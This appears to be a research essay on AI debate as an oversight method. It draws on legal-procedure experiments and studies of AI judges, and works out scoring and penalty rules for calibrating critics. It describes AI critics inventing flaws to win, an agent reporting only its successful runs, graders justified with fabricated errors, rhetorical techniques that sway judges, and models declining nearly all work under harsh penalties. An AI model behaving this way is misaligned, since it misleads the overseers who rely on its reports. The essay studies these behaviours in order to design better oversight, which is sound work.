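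Which procedure worked better depended on what Mr. Right knew. Suppose a man buys a used car whose electrics keep failing, and he sues the seller, who knows the car was once in a flood. If the buyer does not suspect this, the information is private. He asks about the battery and the wiring, and the seller never has to mention the flood. A judge who controls the questioning might go through the car's whole history and find out about it.

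In the correlated condition, what one party knows is connected to what the other is hiding. Suppose the buyer doesn't know about the flood but has found dried mud under the carpet. He now knows exactly what to ask, while a judge who hasn't heard about the mud may spend the hearing on the battery.

In the experiment, inquisitorial procedure revealed more hidden facts and produced more accurate decisions when the information was private. Adversarial procedure did better on both measures when the information was correlated. The design may exaggerate the second result, because real inquisitorial courts let lawyers suggest evidence and ask further questions after the judge has finished. In such a court, a buyer who had found mud could tell the judge about it.

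Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, examined cases in which the decisive fact never came out. For such cases, Shin had predicted that adversarial procedure would be more accurate if one party was better informed than the other, and Dewatripont and Tirole had predicted that it would lead to more moderate outcomes. In a 2004 article using part of the same data, Block and Parker found that decisions were more accurate under inquisitorial procedure, contrary to Shin's prediction. Adversarial referees were more inclined to divide the disputed sum equally, as Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction implied.

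In the car example, an equal division would give the buyer half his money back. If one party should win outright, that answer is always partly wrong but never completely wrong. When a judge has to accept or reject a program, the same uncertainty would appear as low confidence in the verdict, and a reward based only on the verdict would ignore that confidence level.

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) found more favourable results for competition when they tested whether jurors could learn from two competing expert witnesses. Competition led the experts to tell the truth, and the jurors trusted them enough to make better decisions. Murrie and Boccaccini's experts, by contrast, had no reason to expect a challenge. The jury experiment suggests that an opponent can partly restrain partisan experts, though perhaps only if the opponent knows enough to recognise a false statement.

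### Fairness and cost

People generally prefer adversarial procedure, whether or not it is more accurate. Thibaut and Walker put students through a simulated trial for business espionage, in which some believed they were guilty, some believed they were innocent and some didn't know. Both defendants and observers preferred the adversarial version. In another study, students in the United States, England, France and Germany chose it over three alternatives that gave the judge or court-appointed investigators more control. *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (Crombag, 2003) concludes that experimental subjects invariably prefer adversarial procedure, whichever procedure their own country uses.

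Students who didn't yet know which side they would be on also preferred adversarial procedure, so the preference isn't simply a matter of expecting to win. For the people on trial, satisfaction rose by similar amounts when there were two lawyers instead of one, when the lawyer was on the client's side, and when the client chose the lawyer. Only having two lawyers raised observers' satisfaction.

That last result points to a risk in AI debate. A user who watches two AI systems argue is an observer, and may feel that the question has had a fair hearing just because there are two of them, even if both missed the flaw. Sevier's *The truth-justice tradeoff* (2014) treats perceived accuracy and perceived justice as separate, and actual accuracy is distinct from both.

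Judgements of fairness can also depend on whether a partisan seems to be right. In the 1973 experiment, students working for the court usually considered a partisan opponent less fair than a neutral one, but they saw no difference when most of the evidence supported the partisan's side. If users of AI debate react the same way, they may object to a partisan critic only when they already doubt what it argues.

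Diamond and Zeisel thought that Thibaut and Walker had read too much into their results. Students may be less willing than other citizens to let a judge take control, and the inquisitorial versions were sometimes a parody in which the judge learned everything by questioning the parties and decided alone when to stop. In European courts, by contrast, opposing lawyers argue both sides and help decide what evidence the judge hears. The best arrangement might lie between the two extremes, but the experiments could not show this because they compared only the extremes.

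Adversarial procedure also tends to cost more. In an experiment in Lausanne, 234 students played doctors and patients in malpractice disputes over damages of 100 tokens. Before a dispute, the doctor could pay to be careful, which made harm less likely. At trial, both sides spent tokens on their case, and neither got them back. The judge gave the side that deserved to win a head start of 20 tokens in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial one, where the judge's own evidence counted for more. The side that had spent more, counting the head start, won.

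| | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted spending per litigant | 40 | 15 |
| Actual spending, no chance to settle | 53 | 41 |
| Actual spending after settlement talks failed | 75 | 51 |
| Disputes settled, where settlement was possible | 51% | 44% |

Two adversarial litigants spent about 106 tokens between them in a dispute over 100. After failed settlement talks, they spent about 149. Those who failed to settle may have been more aggressive to begin with, so the talks may not have caused the increase. Disputes settled more often in the adversarial version, perhaps because a trial was so expensive, and these additional settlements offset some of the extra cost.

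Careful doctors won more often in the inquisitorial version, but this is weak evidence that inquisitorial judges are more accurate. The researchers designed the game so that the judge's evidence always favoured the right side, and that evidence carried more weight in the inquisitorial version. The experiment is better evidence of how much people spend when they can win by outspending an opponent. Developers of AI debate can limit this kind of contest within a single debate by capping how long each system may search and speak.

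### What an AI critic knows

Accuracy seems to depend more on who knows what than on who is in charge. Questioning by opponents worked better when the party in the right had a clue to what the other was hiding, and questioning by the judge worked better when that party had none. Judges who controlled the questioning also made better guesses when the hidden fact never came out. Partisan searching helps if the first evidence is misleading and hurts if it is a fair sample. People like having two advocates but pay more for them.

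An AI critic reviewing a faulty program is usually closer to the correlated condition. It sees the same task and program as the proposer, and may even be a copy of the same model. It therefore has all the evidence rather than only a clue. In the tree-building example, any reader could have worked out from the task that the smallest possible total was 2n − 1. This is a reason to let opponents argue.

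But a critic is at a disadvantage when an answer depends on work it can't see. Suppose the research agent in Buhl and colleagues' safety case runs an experiment twenty times and reports only the run that succeeded. The finished paper may contain no trace of the other nineteen. The critic is then like the buyer who knows nothing about the flood, and an investigator who could demand the agent's records would be more useful than a determined opponent.

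When the program is sound, the critic told to attack it should lose, and it may be the one hiding something. Suppose it tries ten inputs, finds the program handles them all, and then claims that an untested eleventh will cause a crash. The proposer can check the eleventh input, but neither the proposer nor the judge knows about the ten successes, which would show how little evidence the critic had. The critic's knowledge of the alleged flaw is therefore correlated with the proposer's, but its knowledge of its own search is private.

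Putting the judge in charge is also difficult in practice. Damaska points out that judges can't question witnesses effectively unless they already know something about the case, and that judges who do are tempted to form a theory early and favour whatever fits it. The judge in an AI debate may not know what to ask, so a neutral AI investigator would have to ask the questions.

The students who worked for the court in 1973 are the nearest human equivalent of such an investigator. They bought about as many facts as the partisans overall and gave the judge a fair sample of them. But partisans with a weak case bought about six more facts than the court's students did. An AI critic has a similarly weak case when a program looks sound but contains one subtle bug, and the extra searching might find the bug. However, the students could pass on only genuine facts they had bought from the researchers,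 whereas an AI critic that finds nothing can invent a flaw.

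## Do judges of AI debates discount overstated criticism?

A judge who knows that a developer told the critic to attack could discount the critic's objections. The case against partisan critics assumes that judges discount them too little and that the opponent's reply doesn't correct the remaining error.

Some experiments keep the facts the same and change only how one side presents them, which tests whether a critic could sway the verdict by, for example, calling a small rounding error a catastrophe. Others give the judge a claim that the researchers know to be false, such as a report of a crash that never happens, and count how often the judge accepts it. A judge could do well on one test and badly on the other. None of these experiments had the same judges hear both a critic told to attack and a critic free to agree, so they only indirectly test whether judges discount overstated criticism.

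### Early results with a hidden text

In 2023, Michael and colleagues recruited mostly experienced student debaters to argue over questions about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and both could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time in debates and 74% of the time in consultancy, where a single human expert was assigned the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%).

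Dishonest human consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time, which implies that judges rejected about 12% of the right answers that honest consultants defended. In the debates, where someone always argued against the right answer, judges rejected it and accepted the wrong one 16% of the time. Roughly, then, having an opponent kept judges from accepting many wrong answers and led them to reject few additional right ones, if any.

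Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again with a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy there too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that stronger consultants in those experiments got judges to agree with them more often, which made the judges less accurate. In debate, however, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

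Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of each wrong verdict. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Judges usually turned against a debater they caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to. But in some debates the dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied. This kind of false alarm helps the dishonest debater more when judges punish lying more harshly.

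### Swayed by style

Those judges had no strong opinions beforehand, and the researchers didn't test techniques designed to exploit their biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested such techniques in debates between AIs over who was guilty in four short detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers most often blamed. Each side described the case, made its accusation and replied to the other. The debaters could interpret the evidence as they liked but couldn't invent any.

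The researchers produced an ordinary debate for each story, then had the model rewrite one side's accusation and reply using one of four techniques. Anchoring exploits people's tendency to stick with the first information they get, and verbosity exploits their tendency to mistake length for quality. The other two were jargon that sounds expert but adds nothing, and fallacies such as false dilemmas and straw men. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect. With two versions of each combination, this made 68 debates.

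Each of 369 participants read one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for picking the side that accused the culprit. On average, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Liu and colleagues define the shift as half the difference between verdicts when one side uses a technique and verdicts when the other side does, so moving a technique from one debater to the opponent changed the share of people who believed a given side by about 17 points. The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant, since at most about 80 people saw each technique.

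The average shift of 8.6 points is probably larger than unselected rhetoric would produce, because Liu and colleagues had six AI models judge every rewritten debate before any person saw it. They kept a debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the treated side and none changed the other way, and they rewrote the rest until they passed. This is a reasonable imitation of a debater trained to win against an AI judge.

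The opponent also couldn't point out a straw man, translate the jargon or otherwise respond to the rhetoric, because its speeches were unchanged from the ordinary debate. The experiment shows that people don't fully resist such techniques on their own, but it doesn't show whether a live opponent could neutralise them.

Most of these effects show that judges are swayed by style, not that they accept false flaws. The fallacies come closest to inflated criticism, because a speaker who treats one suspicious act as proof of guilt claims more than the evidence supports. But the error range for the fallacies' effect is −3.9 to 18.0 points, so they may have had no effect. The verbose speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so their effect may not come from length alone.

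After the verdict, participants said whether either side had seemed biased. The 30% who correctly identified the treated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who notice a technique may discount the argument. Alternatively, rejecting a side may make people more likely to call it biased.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but each story always used the same order, so the two stories in which the truth came first may have been easier. Participants did barely better than chance overall, and judges with so little idea of the answer may be unusually easy to sway. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right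 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helped when judges did their own checking.

AI judges' decisions also depend on which model is arguing. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had 20 set-ups of AI models judge 15 real appeal cases on which the human judges had disagreed. Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote arguments for both parties, and the researchers drew the arguments at random. If only the case mattered, each advocate would win about half the time. Instead, the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of cases on average, depending on the judge. The best advocate beat the worst in 63% of cases before the least persuadable judge and in just over 90% before the most persuadable.

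These cases have no agreed right answer, so the results measure how easily the judges are persuaded, not how often they are wrong. Judges are supposed to follow the better argument, but it is hard to say which arguments were better. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on 100, when about 90 agreements would be expected by chance.

A judge that seems hard to persuade may just be unable to follow the argument. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was among the judges least affected by the advocates' skill, but it changed 58% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides. The other judges changed between 11% and 38% of theirs. A developer who looked only for resistance to skilled advocates might choose a judge that is close to guessing.

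The way an objection is presented can also affect the judge's decision. In a test with only one advocate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% of its decisions when it read the case afresh with an argument for the other side, and 55% when the argument came as a reply to its own earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to a trained tendency to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern, so asking an AI judge for a provisional verdict before the critic speaks could make it more or less resistant to the criticism, depending on the model.

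### Accepting a false answer

Later in 2026, Carro and colleagues measured how often judges accept a false claim. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, with one assigned to defend a true statement and the other a false one. In one debate, the true statement was that American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it dealt only with exploratory research. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate, so the researchers could separate people whom the debate had corrected from people who already knew the answer.

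In debate, the share of human judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although judges became more confident. This is good evidence that people can partly correct for a speaker who has to defend a falsehood, but not that they correct fully, since 42% of the debate judges still chose the false statement.

The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. The debate group started below chance, so if many of the first answers were guesses, some of the rise could have happened without any effect from debate. With groups of about 90 and 80 people, the difference between the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% is too small to show that debate did better.

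Judges' confidence was a useful but limited guide to whether they were right. When Carro and colleagues pooled their single judges with those who went on to discuss the case in groups, 61% had the right answer after the debate. Judges reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 in 28% of judgements, and 75% of those were right.

AI judges had less room to improve because most of them already had the relevant facts. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, the only significant gain among the five commercial models when they judged without an assigned belief. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than chance. For judges like Gemma, the debater assigned to the false side lowered accuracy by more than the honest debater could restore.

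Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to hold a false belief about the topic and stay in character, but to change their minds if they heard strong enough reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. Claude may have failed to improve because it was following the instruction, not because it couldn't see which side was right.

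Adding more judges didn't reliably help. In panels of seven copies of the same model, minority judges who had the right answer gave it up during discussion 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, which also had different personas, minority judges gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time and switched to it 27.8% of the time.

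Half of the statements in these debates were false, but many real proposers are right most of the time, and the judge may know it. Recchia and colleagues reproduced this situation in an experiment with 192 people. Each participant answered four two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an older OpenAI model that had the right answer to three of the four, and the researchers told them it was usually right. Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers.

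Among people who hadn't read these arguments, talking to the model multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about five on average, compared with about three among people who had read both. Those who had read the arguments did better than the others when the model was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. But the statistical tests didn't clearly show that they had become more sceptical only where scepticism was justified. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly different from the others' 69%. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer the model gave.

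Reading a case against the model's answer made people warier of that answer, but it seems to have raised their threshold for accepting answers more than it improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The extra wariness helps only if it applies mainly to wrong answers.

Some people found the model's mistakes by questioning it. In 72 conversations, a participant reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several questions. In another 20, the model simply gave the right answer this time.

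In Recchia and colleagues' second study, people grew more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. A judge with this bias towards the proposer will discount inflated criticism, but only because they discount criticism in general, including when it is sound.

### Believing an accusation

In the party game Werewolf, some players are secretly wolves, and the villagers try to identify them. Wolves have an incentive to accuse villagers falsely. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, had AI models play 200 games and picked out 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or directly accused them. They then showed the games to 40 set-ups of open-weight models, each taking a villager's point of view. Before reading each message, the models rated how likely the accused was to be a wolf,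 from −3 to +3. After reading it, they rated how far it had changed their view, also from −3 to +3. The table shows the average change in suspicion of the accused.

| Speaker | Voiced suspicion | Direct accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Villager | +0.49 | +0.98 |
| Wolf | +0.30 | +0.74 |

A direct accusation moved the models twice as far as a voiced suspicion when it came from a villager, and about two and a half times as far when it came from a wolf. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring what a critic gains by overstating. The players chose their own words, so some direct accusations may have come with better arguments. But if wording alone accounts for much of the difference, a critic that is unsure of a flaw has good reason to sound certain.

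The models may have been right to become more suspicious, because if most players are villagers, an accusation is some evidence against the accused. Accusations from wolves also raised their suspicion less than accusations from villagers did, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But once they trusted a wolf, they believed its accusations about as much as a trusted villager's (+0.96 and +0.94).

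Distrust gave the larger models some protection. When models with at least 30 billion parameters already thought, correctly, that the accuser was a wolf, they became slightly less suspicious of the accused (−0.12), while the smallest models still became more suspicious (+0.30). A debate judge can have the same protection from the start, because the developer can tell it that the critic had to attack. But the larger models also largely ignored villagers whom they wrongly distrusted (+0.10). A judge that distrusts all critics raises fewer false alarms but also misses real flaws.

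These results probably exaggerate the danger for debate in one respect, since the models gave their ratings before the accused could reply. The experiment also left out the leading commercial models, which may be better judges.

### When the accused has a lawyer

Opposing arguments can correct accusations that a judge would otherwise accept. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied AI models that predict criminal verdicts from the facts in written judgments. Those facts tend to follow the prosecution's account, and the models convict too many people. Jeong and Lee had one copy of a model act as the judge and another as a defence lawyer. The judge considered whether the act was a crime, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible. At each step, the lawyer argued for the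 defendant and the judge reconsidered.

The test used 3,412 real South Korean judgments. Without the lawyer, the model Qwen-2.5-7B convicted 84% of the defendants whom the courts had acquitted, and acquitted 10% of those the courts had convicted. With the lawyer, the figures were 17% and 31%. The model's ability to distinguish between the two groups, calculated with signal-detection formulas, rose from about 0.3 to 1.5, so the change wasn't only due to greater leniency.

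The lawyer may not account for all of the improvement, since the version without it also used a simpler procedure. In another set of cases, where an AI had rewritten some facts to make defendants innocent, Jeong and Lee changed only whether there was a lawyer. Adding the lawyer cut false convictions from 39% to 23% but raised wrongful acquittals from 2% to 22%, and discernment fell from 2.3 to 1.5. They describe the lawyer as a counterweight that moves the point at which the judge convicts.

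The effect also depended on the model. On the real judgments, Llama-3.1-8B convicted more innocent defendants under the new procedure (46% compared with 37%), though it acquitted far fewer guilty ones. GPT-4.1-mini's rate of false convictions hardly changed, going from 60% to 58%.

When Jeong and Lee replaced the defence lawyer with a neutral critic on the rewritten cases, the judge convicted 56% of innocent defendants, more than it did with no critic. They say that without orders to look for reasonable doubt, the model tends to approve the account it receives. This is evidence that assigning a side can be useful, but the side here was the defence. In an AI debate, the proposer already defends the answer under attack, so the result supports keeping the proposer's reply more than it supports ordering the critic to attack.

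The judge could also accept the lawyer's arguments too readily. Jeong and Lee added the lawyer, with no prosecutor to answer the doubts it raised, to a model that other researchers had already trained to recognise innocent defendants. The combination acquitted 99.6% of guilty defendants.

A small change in the lawyer's manner had a large effect. On the real judgments, Qwen convicted 17% of innocent defendants when the lawyer argued forcefully and 59% when Jeong and Lee gave the lawyer a softer persona. The softer lawyer may have raised fewer good points and argued them less forcefully. But the facts of each case were the same, and a judge who properly allowed for the lawyer's zeal would have been less affected by the change.

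## How a debate protocol can be calibrated

Judges don't reliably discount a critic's exaggeration, so a developer who wants accurate verdicts has to limit it through the rules of the debate. Asking the critic to be fair is unlikely to be enough, since telling human experts to consider both sides did little to remove their bias. The developer can change who is assigned a side, whether the critic may report that it found no flaws, what the critic is rewarded for, whether the proposer can respond, and how the judge checks claims.

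### Sides and silence

A critic assigned to attack can't wave a wrong answer through, as critics free to agree sometimes do, but it can't vouch for a sound one either. A developer could instead put a neutral critic beside a partisan one. Take the two hypothetical critics from the earlier worked example, who review 1,000 answers of which 100 are flawed. The neutral critic objects to 70% of the flawed answers and 5% of the sound ones, and the partisan to 95% and 30%. If their errors are independent, the answers divide like this:

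| Who objects | Answers | Flawed answers among them | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both critics | 80 | 66.5 | 83% |
| Only the partisan | 285 | 28.5 | 10% |
| Only the neutral critic | 35 | 3.5 | 10% |
| Neither | 600 | 1.5 | 0.25% |

The judge could reject the 80 answers that both critics condemn, accept the 600 that neither condemns, and use the available checking time on the other 320. This requires twice as much criticism, and it is optimistic to assume that the critics are independent. Two copies of one model will often misread a program in the same way, as the agents that endorsed the false OpenSSL report presumably did. The neutral critic should at least finish its report before it sees the partisan's.

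The arrangement must also allow the partisan critic to report no flaw. Its silence is then informative, and it does not have to invent a complaint about a perfect answer. But the critic may use this option to avoid work, or training may remove its benefit. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports that a model trained to check mathematical solutions on an unbalanced mix of right and wrong answers soon learned to call nearly everything wrong, while training on a balanced mix was fairly stable. A critic therefore needs plenty of sound answers in its training, and a reward for recognising them.

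The critic should also be free to change its position at any point in the debate, so that it can report a flaw it discovers late, as in the tree-building example.

### When to object

A critic that is free to stay silent needs to know how sure it should be before it speaks. Suppose a miss does harm M, a false alarm does harm F, and the critic thinks the chance of a flaw is q. Staying silent costs qM on average, and objecting costs (1 − q)F. Objecting is better when qM is larger, which means when q exceeds

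q* = F / (F + M)

If raising a false objection is as bad as missing a real flaw, the critic should object when a flaw is more likely than not. If missing a flaw is nine times as bad, the critic should object whenever the probability of a flaw is above 10%. Most of its objections could then be wrong, which is acceptable as long as it doesn't present a 15% chance of a flaw as a certainty.

A critic trained by reward will follow this threshold only if the reward makes it worthwhile. Say that reporting a real flaw earns g and staying silent earns nothing. The judge accepts a false objection with probability u, in which case it also earns g. Otherwise the critic pays a penalty p. An objection then earns, on average,

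q × g + (1 − q) × [u × g − (1 − u) × p]

The critic should break even exactly at the threshold. Setting this expression to zero at q = q* and solving for p gives

p = g × [q*/(1 − q*) + u] / (1 − u)

With q* = 0.5 and a judge who accepts one false objection in five, the penalty is g × (1 + 0.2)/0.8, or 1.5g. If the judge accepts half of them, it is g × (1 + 0.5)/0.5, or 3g. The penalty must be larger when the judge is easier to fool, because false objections succeed more often and are penalized less often.

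| Threshold q* | u = 0 | u = 0.2 | u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11g | 0.39g | 1.22g |
| 0.5 | 1g | 1.5g | 3g |
| 0.9 | 9g | 11.5g | 19g |

In an ordinary win-or-lose game, the critic loses as much from a failed objection as it gains from a successful one, so p = g. If the judge accepts half of all false objections, the critic has no reason to withhold any objection, because on average it breaks even on those it knows to be false and gains from those with any chance of being true.

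When the judge is never fooled, the formula reduces to g × q*/(1 − q*). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes a matching rule for exams, in which a model is told to answer only if its confidence exceeds t and loses t/(1 − t) points for each mistake.

The penalty formula is an illustration, and a developer shouldn't copy its numbers. It assumes that:

- the judge accepts every real flaw;
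- the critic estimates q accurately and maximises its average reward;
- the developer knows u, and u is the same for every false objection.

None of these is likely to hold exactly. In Carro and colleagues' debates, 42% of the human judges still chose the false statement at the end, so u may be large. It will probably rise as training makes the critic more persuasive, so a developer would have to remeasure it after each round of training.

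The assumption about real flaws matters most, because if it is wrong, a harsh penalty can deter true objections. Suppose the developer sets p = 3g and the judge rejects some true objections. A critic that is certain of a flaw gains g if the judge accepts its objection and loses 3g if the judge rejects it. Once the judge rejects more than a quarter of true objections, the critic does best to say nothing, even about a bug it has seen crash the program. If the judge rejects one in five true objections and still accepts half of the false ones, the critic needs to be 83% sure before it speaks, although the developer was aiming for 50%.

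Overestimating the judge's gullibility has a similar effect. With the same penalty and a judge who accepts every true objection but only one in five false ones, the critic withholds any objection to which it assigns less than a 69% chance of being true.

### Getting a model to respond to the penalty

The easiest way to apply a penalty is to describe it in the prompt. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested this with 11 leading models on mathematics, medical and science questions. The models were told that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know". They typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time, while getting more than 10% of the questions wrong. However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that models declined more often when the instructions set a higher confidence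 threshold, though they gave their own confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it deserved. So a threshold in the prompt may have some effect, but a developer can't assume it will have the intended effect.

Applying the penalty during training worked better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles, giving one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of one point, wrong answers fell from about 15% to below 2%, and the model declined far more of the hard puzzles than the easy ones. With a penalty of 10, the model at one point declined 97% of the easy puzzles before it recovered. With a penalty of 20, it eventually declined every puzzle.

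In a larger model trained on mathematics problems, caution reduced right answers more gradually. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 cut wrong answers from 6.25% to 2.75%, but it also cut right answers from 87.6% to about 63%. The model lost roughly seven right answers for each mistake it avoided. That is worthwhile if a mistake really is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, but not if the developer chose 10 only to be safe.

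These experiments concern answering questions, and criticism may differ, since a critic can usually find something to say about any answer. But the reward is calculated the same way, and it has the same technical problem, which He, He and colleagues (2026) identified in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. In GRPO, a common training method, the model produces several responses to the same prompt, and the trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's spread. Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of one program, of which six earn the full reward and two incur the penalty. After the division, each penalised critique counts as −1.73, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain all three outcomes (reward, penalty and silence), and He and colleagues found that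 such groups were rare. A developer could therefore double the penalty for false objections and see almost no change.

He and his colleagues removed the division, but very large penalties then made training unstable. Multiplying every reward for a given threshold by the same number doesn't change the threshold, so they could shrink the penalties for high thresholds as training went on. One of their models learned to decline 19% of questions when prompted for 10% confidence and 49% when prompted for 90%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

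### Winning, or being right

All of these methods reward the critic based on whether the judge accepts an objection. This reward can be given even when nobody knows the truth, which is the situation debate is meant for. But the critic gets the same reward for fooling the judge as for finding a real flaw. A developer who can establish the truth in some cases, by planting bugs or running hidden tests, can reward accuracy in those cases and hope that the critic will also be accurate in others.

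A model rewarded only for accurate verdicts can still invent errors, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained a model to grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded it for coming close to a human expert's grade. On a flawed proof, the model could earn the full reward by giving the right grade and justifying it with errors that weren't there. So they trained a second model to check whether each reported error existed and justified the grade, and multiplied the reward by the second model's score. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades remained as accurate as before.

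The improvement is somewhat circular, because the checking model supplied both the training reward and the quality scores. The approach still seems sensible, since confirming a specific error is usually easier than finding one. It works best when the critic has to identify where the fault is. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) covers a similar check for models that review images, and reports better results when the reviewer marked a fault's location than when it described the fault in words. For a program, the equivalent would be a line number and an input that makes the program fail.

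### Scoring stated probabilities

A critic that can only object or stay silent can't show whether it is 51% sure of a flaw or certain. Asking for a probability lets it express the difference, provided that it expects the highest reward for reporting its true belief. A proper scoring rule is a formula that meets this condition. The best-known is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the flaw is real and 0 if it isn't.

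Suppose a critic believes there is a 30% chance of a bug and is scored by squared error, where lower is better. If it says 30%, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If it says 90% to alarm the judge, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. The critic gets its lowest expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

On its own, this rule would let a critic get a perfect score by making only absurd objections and giving each a probability of zero. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) solved the same problem for models that answer questions and state their confidence. They gave one point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier score. A model that is right with probability q and reports q as its confidence then scores q² on average, so greater accuracy always raises its average score. They prove that this works for suitably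 bounded scoring rules but can fail for the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no limit. With the logarithmic score, an honest 50% answer scores about −0.19 on average, which is worse than the zero a model would get for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero.

In their experiments, a model trained this way on questions about several documents answered 62.1% correctly, compared with 63.0% for ordinary training. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. The gap was still 0.21 on unfamiliar kinds of questions, so a critic calibrated on code may not be calibrated on research papers.

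The same reward, applied to criticism, would give the critic q² for every objection honestly labelled with a chance q of being right. The critic would then have a reason to submit as many objections as possible, however doubtful. Subtracting a small amount for each objection would fix this. If the amount is 0.04, an objection is worth making only if its chance of being right is above 20%.

Severity needs a score too, since a critic could state honest probabilities and still call every bug critical. The critic can divide 100% among "no flaw", "minor", "serious" and "critical", and the developer can add up the squared gaps between those probabilities and the outcome across the four categories. That total is also a proper scoring rule. Severity forecasts also help the developer decide what to address, because a 1% chance of a $10,000 problem deserves more attention than a 20% chance of a $100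 problem. However, reviewers have to judge afterwards how severe each flaw was, and they will disagree about that more than about whether a program crashed.

The effect of any scoring rule depends on who supplies the outcome. If the developer uses the judge's verdict in place of the truth, the critic learns to predict what the judge will believe. Even if the critic is well calibrated, 95% confidence in an objection then means only that the objection is very likely to persuade the judge.

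### Replies and checks

The proposer's right of reply matters most when the critic has a reason to overreach, as the cross-examiner does in Fluet and Lanzi's model. It matters less when the critic raises few false alarms, and the proposer can also use it to persuade the judge to reject a true objection.

A sensible compromise is to allow a reply only when the critic objects. In the example with 1,000 answers, the neutral critic would trigger 115 replies and the partisan one 365. As another protection, Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block types of claim on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. A proposer could block an objection that rests on an alarming analogy, but a dishonest proposer could also block awkward truths.

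Telling the judge to verify has had mixed results. The same instructions helped one of Elasky and colleagues' judges and led another to invent bugs. People don't always benefit from more checking either. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people could question a model before answering. On factual questions, those who went beyond a single exchange were less likely to be right, though they may have asked more because the questions were harder. In the team's own study of online research, people still grew more confident in wrong answers when the model told them how to check its claims.

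An instruction to run one particular test is safer than a general instruction to be careful. For code, running the critic's own fix alongside the original program exposes many false objections, and the judge doesn't need to understand either version. Better checking also reduces the penalty needed. If it cuts the share of false objections that the judge accepts from a half to a fifth, the penalty in the example falls from 3g to 1.5g, which makes it less risky to raise true objections.

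### A critic that only estimates

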